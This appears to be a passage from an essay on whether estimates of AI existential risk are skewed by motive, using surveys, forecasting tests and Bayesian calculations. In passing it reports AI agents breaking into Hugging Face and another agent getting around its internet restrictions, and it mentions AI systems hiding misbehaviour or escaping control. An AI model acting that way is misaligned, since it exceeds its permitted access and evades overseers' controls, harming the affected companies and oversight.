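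Kokotajlo's revisions are some evidence that he doesn't always move towards alarm. But Augenblick and Rabin show that researchers can't judge whether a forecaster revises too much without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was each time. A two-year shift is large for someone who was sure of the date to within a year, but small for someone whose range covered thirty years. We also can't infer much about Kokotajlo's p(doom) from his revisions, because he could expect AI sooner and still come to think it would be safer.

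### A talk at Harvard

At the Harvard event in March 2026, researchers asked audience members for their p(doom) before and after they heard from Nate Soares, a pessimist. The researchers told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 who changed their estimate, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

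Newcomers moved the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The experts' shift could be chance, since two people equally likely to move either way would both move down a quarter of the time. Before the event, newcomers and experts gave similar estimates, which is some evidence against people in such audiences becoming more pessimistic the longer they study the arguments.

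The rise by itself isn't evidence of bias. Soares may have argued better than people expected, which would justify raising their estimates, and they would tend to do so together because they all heard the same talk. It would be more suspicious if audiences became more worried after every such talk. An unbiased audience that knows the speaker will argue for doom should allow for that beforehand, and its average estimate should fall when the arguments are weaker than it expected. Researchers could check this by repeating the survey at a dozen events, including some where an optimist speaks. They should also ask again a month later, because people may have felt pressure to agree in the room. It would help if someone other than the speaker ran the study, since Soares wrote this one with Kestin.

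### A fairer test

In all these studies, nobody knew how far an unbiased person should have updated. Pessimists and optimists could partly solve this problem by writing down in advance, for each of many possible events, how likely they think it is and what their p(doom) will be if it happens and if it doesn't. Unlike Smith's check in January 2028, this would give each person a number to compare with the p(doom) they later report.

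Suppose Ruth is at 40% and Tom is at 1%, and they consider two events that could happen by the end of next year. In the first, AI agents attack an outside company without authorisation. In the second, independent testers confirm a method that reliably catches AI systems hiding misbehaviour.

| Person and event | Chance of the event | p(doom) if it happens | p(doom) if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
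| Ruth, attack | 80% | 42% | 32% |
| Ruth, reliable method | 25% | 25% | 45% |
| Tom, attack | 20% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Tom, reliable method | 60% | 0.6% | 1.6% |

Each row obeys the martingale property, meaning that the person's possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average to the present estimate. For the attack, Ruth's average is 0.8 × 42 + 0.2 × 32 = 40. Someone whose numbers don't average out this way has made a mistake, whatever happens later.

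Suppose the attack happens and Ruth goes up to 50%, although she promised to stop at 42%. Later, testers confirm the reliable method, and she comes down by 2 points when she had promised about 15. She might have good reasons each time, because real events differ from the ones people imagined. But if, across thirty events, she kept raising her estimate more than she had promised after bad news and lowering it less than she had promised after good news, that would be strong evidence of asymmetric updating. The same comparison could show the opposite bias in Tom if he kept updating too little on bad news and too much on good news.

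People could cheat on the test by promising tiny revisions, so that no event could embarrass them. But they would have to admit publicly that almost nothing in the next few years could change their minds. The test would also need many events, since a few revisions, like Yudkowsky's two reversals at MIRI, can't establish a pattern. And if Ruth's friends had pushed her estimate up before she started, she could keep every promise and her estimate could still be too high.

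### What 2026 could have shown

The year 2026 would have been a good time to run this test. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in September another of the company's agents got around its internet restrictions. Optimists could point to improvements in alignment methods over the same period. Each side therefore had evidence supporting its view and some that should have made it reconsider.

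Pessimists who say they saw such attacks coming can't also say the attacks made them much more worried. If Ruth's estimate was 40% and she had thought an attack like the one on Hugging Face was 90% likely, the attack could raise her estimate to 44% at most. If it raised her estimate to 60%, either she had thought it was at most two-thirds likely or she overreacted. Carlsmith complains about worriers who claim credit for a prediction afterwards but would have stayed just as confident if it had failed.

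Optimists face the same choice. If Tom had thought such an attack was only 10% likely, it could have raised his estimate tenfold. He could reasonably answer that agents breaking into a company during a test is weak evidence about extinction, but that answer would be more convincing if he had given it in June. Ruth could likewise say that alignment methods that work on today's systems may fail on much stronger ones. She would then have to explain why misbehaviour by today's systems is better evidence about stronger ones than good behaviour.

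Hardly anyone on either side seems to have published a p(doom) both before and after July. Dario Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face when he called for slower development in September, but that change in what he wanted companies to do doesn't show whether his estimate of the danger changed. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in late July didn't give estimates either.

Some earlier surveys could still help. The AI safety leaders who met in February estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment five months before the attack. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about major harms from AI in May and June. If the organisers put the same questions to the same people again, we would learn whose estimates had changed and in which direction. But nobody recorded how much these people had expected such events to change their estimates,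 so we still couldn't tell who had changed theirs too much.

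## How far should a known motive discount an estimate?

Suppose someone ran such a test for years and it showed that Ruth had been keeping her estimate at 40% to please her friends. Her estimate rests partly on arguments that other people can check and partly on her own judgment, which they can't. Her motive is therefore a reason to trust the estimate less, even if her arguments are good, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

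### When the origin of a belief matters

Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a belief merely because of how it arose. Maarten Boudry gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). When Western countries considered banning smoking in public, the tobacco industry pointed out that Nazi Germany had done it first. This was irrelevant because there is overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful.

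But Boudry thinks a belief's origins matter when we lack such evidence. If a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone, and you learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you will stop taking the claim seriously. The CIA could still be listening, but his word was your only reason to think so.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008). The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but that origin no longer matters because experiments have confirmed the structure. When the evidence is less clear, Yudkowsky advises distrusting people with suspect motives if they can't offer arguments that don't depend on their own authority. Where technical arguments exist, he gives them priority over any analysis of the speaker's flaws. This rule favors Yudkowsky, a pessimist who has published many arguments, but Boudry reached much the same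 view without writing about AI.

An argument can also pass every check and still mislead. One of Yudkowsky's readers described a drug company scientist who carefully and honestly shows that a drug doesn't cause the side effect most likely to sink it, but spends so much effort on this that he never looks for others. (Communities worried about AI may have a similar problem if their members mostly look for arguments on one side.)

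*When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) adds that an unreliable origin can show that a belief is unjustified without showing that it is false. Wishful thinking is unreliable, but what people wish for is sometimes true. A belief's origin counts against its truth only if the process behind it is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement's examples include teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents do. To use Ruth's motive as evidence of safety, a critic would have to show that people like her are more likely to warn when the danger is small than when it is large.

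Most p(doom) figures mix checkable arguments with judgment. Suppose Ruth gives an 80% chance that AI far more capable than people will exist by 2040, and a 50% chance that it will then kill everyone. A reader compares the 80% with published measurements of AI progress and accepts it. He can also check the logic of Ruth's argument that such a system might escape control, but he can't look up how often that happens. If his own guess at the chance that it would kill everyone was 5%, his p(doom) should lie between 4% (80% of 5%) and 40% (80% of 50%), depending on how far he trusts Ruth's judgment. Ruth's motive matters when he decides how much weight to give her judgment, even though it didn't affect the measurements.

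Judgment may account for a very large part of an estimate of AI risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that our uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance, not randomness. It uses the example of a six-sided die on which one side has a star and three others might, so the chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six. Someone who gives a single number has to guess where in that range the chance lies, and a motive can easily influence that guess.

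### What a biased warning is worth

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to discount a warning. We multiply the odds we gave to the risk being high before we heard the warning by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the warning is if the risk is high than if it is low.

Suppose an unbiased expert would warn us with probability 0.8 if the risk were high and 0.2 if it were low. Her warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. A reader who thought the risk had a 10% chance of being high (odds of 1 to 9) should move to odds of 4 to 9, or about 31%.

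Now suppose that half of all such speakers would warn regardless of the evidence, and the reader can't tell which half she is listening to. If the risk is high, the chance of a warning is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If it is low, the chance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the reader should only move from 10% to about 14%. More generally, if a share m would warn regardless,

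likelihood ratio = (m + 0.8(1 − m)) / (m + 0.2(1 − m))

| Share who would warn regardless | Likelihood ratio of a warning | A 10% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 31% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 25% |
| 25% | 2.1 | 19% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 100% | 1 | 10% |

Even a few speakers who would warn regardless of the risk make warnings much weaker evidence, because they add many warnings in the case where the risk is low and warnings should be rare. But even if everyone would warn regardless, the reader's estimate stays at 10%, because a motive removes evidence of danger without creating evidence of safety. A reader who had already moved to 31%, and then learns that half of the speakers would warn regardless, should go back down to 14%. She is only undoing an increase that she shouldn't have made, although the drop may feel like good news about AI.

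The table assumes that a biased speaker ignores the evidence. A speaker who exaggerates by a predictable amount is much more useful, like a thermometer that we know always reads three degrees too high. If Ruth's friends always lead her to double the odds, we can halve them without losing any information. Her 40% is odds of 2 to 3, which become 1 to 3, or 25%.

Nobody has measured what share of pessimists would warn regardless, or how much the others exaggerate. Readers have to guess, and their guesses may be motivated too. Yudkowsky advises people to be suspicious of accusations about where a belief came from when they already dislike the belief, so someone who finds pessimists annoying should probably be wary of choosing 90%.

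### Reassurances, and warnings that sell products

The same calculation applies to optimists. An unbiased expert would reassure us with probability 0.2 if the risk is high and 0.8 if it is low. The ratio is 0.25, so their reassurance should lower a 10% estimate to 2.7%. If half of the engineers at an AI company would reassure us regardless, because they own shares or like their colleagues, the probabilities rise to 0.6 and 0.9, the ratio becomes 0.67, and the estimate falls only to 6.9%.

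Warnings from these engineers keep their full weight. Only the unbiased half ever warn, so the chance of a warning is 0.4 if the risk is high and 0.1 if it is low, and the ratio is still 4. For the same reason, a reassurance from a group where half would warn regardless keeps its full ratio of 0.25. A newcomer to a group of worried researchers should therefore give the most weight to the member who puts the risk at 2%.

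Discounting an estimate for a motive only works if we know which way the motive points. An AI company's leaders have obvious reasons to reassure the public, but if warnings also make their products sound powerful, some leaders may warn whatever the evidence. Suppose that 40% of them would always reassure, 20% would always warn, and 40% follow the evidence, warning 80% of the time if the risk is high and 20% of the time if it is low. The chance of a warning is then 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52 if the risk is high and 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.28 if it is low. A warning is about 1.9 times as likely when the risk is high, so it should raise a 10% estimate that the risk is high to about 17%. It would raise the estimate to about 31% if no leaders would always warn.

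Each motive makes one kind of statement less informative, so the two don't cancel out. In this example, a reassurance has a ratio of 0.67, so we learn little from these leaders whatever they say. The discount should be smaller for warnings that would make poor advertising. For example, a leader who says "our company isn't careful enough" probably wouldn't impress investors, while one who says "our next model may be too powerful" could.

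### Why many speakers may count as few

If one unbiased warning has a likelihood ratio of 4, five independent ones have a combined ratio of 4⁵ = 1,024, which would raise an estimate of 10% to 99%. Hearing five people agree shouldn't make anyone that confident, because we can't assume they are independent. If they all took their view from the same essay, and only its writer weighed the evidence, their five warnings count as one and should raise the estimate only to 31%.

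Usually we don't know how independent people's judgments are. Suppose there is an even chance that all five are repeating one person's judgment and an even chance that each reached her own. The ratio is then about 5.6, which raises 10% to about 38%. In this case, five people from one community count as much as about one and a quarter independent speakers. Two people who had never met or read the same authors would raise the same 10% to 64%.

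A motive that affects a whole group calls for a larger discount. Suppose ten members of a community all warn us, and there is an even chance that social pressure would have made every one of them do so regardless of the risk. Their warnings are then only about 1.1 times as likely if the risk is high as if it is low, so they raise an estimate of 10% to just 11%. A single warning from the same community would have raised it to 14%. Pressure would make the group unanimous, while ten unbiased people would all warn only about 11% of the time even if the risk were high. Some disagreement within a group, like the wide spread among the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, therefore suggests that its members are being honest.

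Klement describes people who argue that a belief must be true because its truth best explains why so many hold it. A critic can answer that pressure to conform explains the agreement better. That defeats the argument, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. The same caution applies to agreement among optimists, such as engineers who trained at the same few companies or superforecasters who spent a summer debating AI with one another.

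People who sign the same letter may not be making the same claim. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause in AI training attracted more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. For *Why They're Worried*, a student paper from MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories and got 37 contributions. Many of the contributors didn't expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter described. They worried about misinformation, lost jobs or the concentration of power, and hardly any had much hope of a pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small, but it suggests that we can't count each signature as a separate warning of extinction.

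### Do optimists just not know the arguments?

Before discounting someone's estimate because they have a motive, we should ask whether something else explains the estimate. Severin Field tested one possible explanation, unfamiliarity with the arguments, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, and asked how well they knew various concepts and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

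Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

Many of the experts knew little about the ideas behind the second view. One is instrumental convergence, the claim that intelligent systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. 63% of those surveyed had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn off a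 badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His data support this only modestly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risk was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. It is also unclear which causes which, because people who find the danger plausible are more likely to keep reading about it. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and most came from the fellowship that funded the survey. They knew the concepts and were far more worried than everyone else, so part of the correlation may come from a handful of people who chose safety research because they were worried.

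People can understand an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the experts expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, although most didn't know the term for the argument. The most worried participants also knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so a critic could use Field's reasoning to say that pessimism comes from not knowing how AI systems work.

Field also had each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. None clearly changed participants' views. If optimism came mainly from unfamiliarity, we might expect the warnings to have some effect, but reading for under five minutes is a weak test.

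The Harvard survey points the other way. Newcomers and experts began with similar estimates, but after the talk, more knowledgeable participants tended to give lower ones (a correlation of −0.25). Both samples were small and self-selected, so they don't show how knowledge affects p(doom) in general. A better test would be to randomly assign sceptics to a long course on the arguments for AI risk, and pessimists to an equally long course on building AI systems, and see whose estimates changed.

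### Different starting points

Two people can also read the same evidence fairly and end up far apart because they started far apart. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann that rational people who begin with identical probabilities can't disagree if their current probabilities and rationality are common knowledge among them. So a lasting disagreement doesn't have to mean that someone is irrational. The two sides may have begun with different probabilities, or may not know what the other honestly believes.

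In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned experts' estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. If both groups then saw evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 and treated it identically, the experts would move to 50% and the sceptics to about 0.5%. The gap would grow from about 20 percentage points to about 50, although nobody had reasoned badly. An observer could easily mistake the sceptics' small change for stubbornness.

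When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics' estimate of 30% was close to the other group's 40%. People who only wanted to dismiss the danger would be unlikely to say 30%. The sceptics may instead have started by assuming that the world changes slowly, though it is also easier to admit a danger that is centuries away.

Their failure to converge isn't unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% gave a complicated answer. Scholars have reputations to protect too, so these figures don't rule out motives, but they suggest that we should expect little movement even on less dire subjects.

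In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk to find the root disagreements. On average, 40.1% of the root disagreements in a pair were about what causes what, 25.7% were about forecasts, 19.0% were about present facts, and only 11.1% were about values. For example, Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually and whether people could recover from its failures.

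This is what we would expect if the two sides had different background assumptions. But it doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because the evidence is thinnest on causes and forecasts, and people can most easily believe what they want there. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, and what guests say on a podcast may not be what convinced them.

Selection can explain why safety researchers as a group are more worried than engineers, but not why two people who read the same arguments disagreed in the first place. Different starting estimates can explain that disagreement, whatever its size, but they need explaining too. Ruth may have started with a high estimate because of what she knew about earlier technologies, or because her friends' estimates were high.

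A wide gap between the two sides is poor evidence that either side's view is motivated. Suppose we would expect such a gap 95% of the time if motives shaped people's views and 80% of the time if people started from different assumptions. After seeing the gap, someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability of the first from 50% to only 54%.
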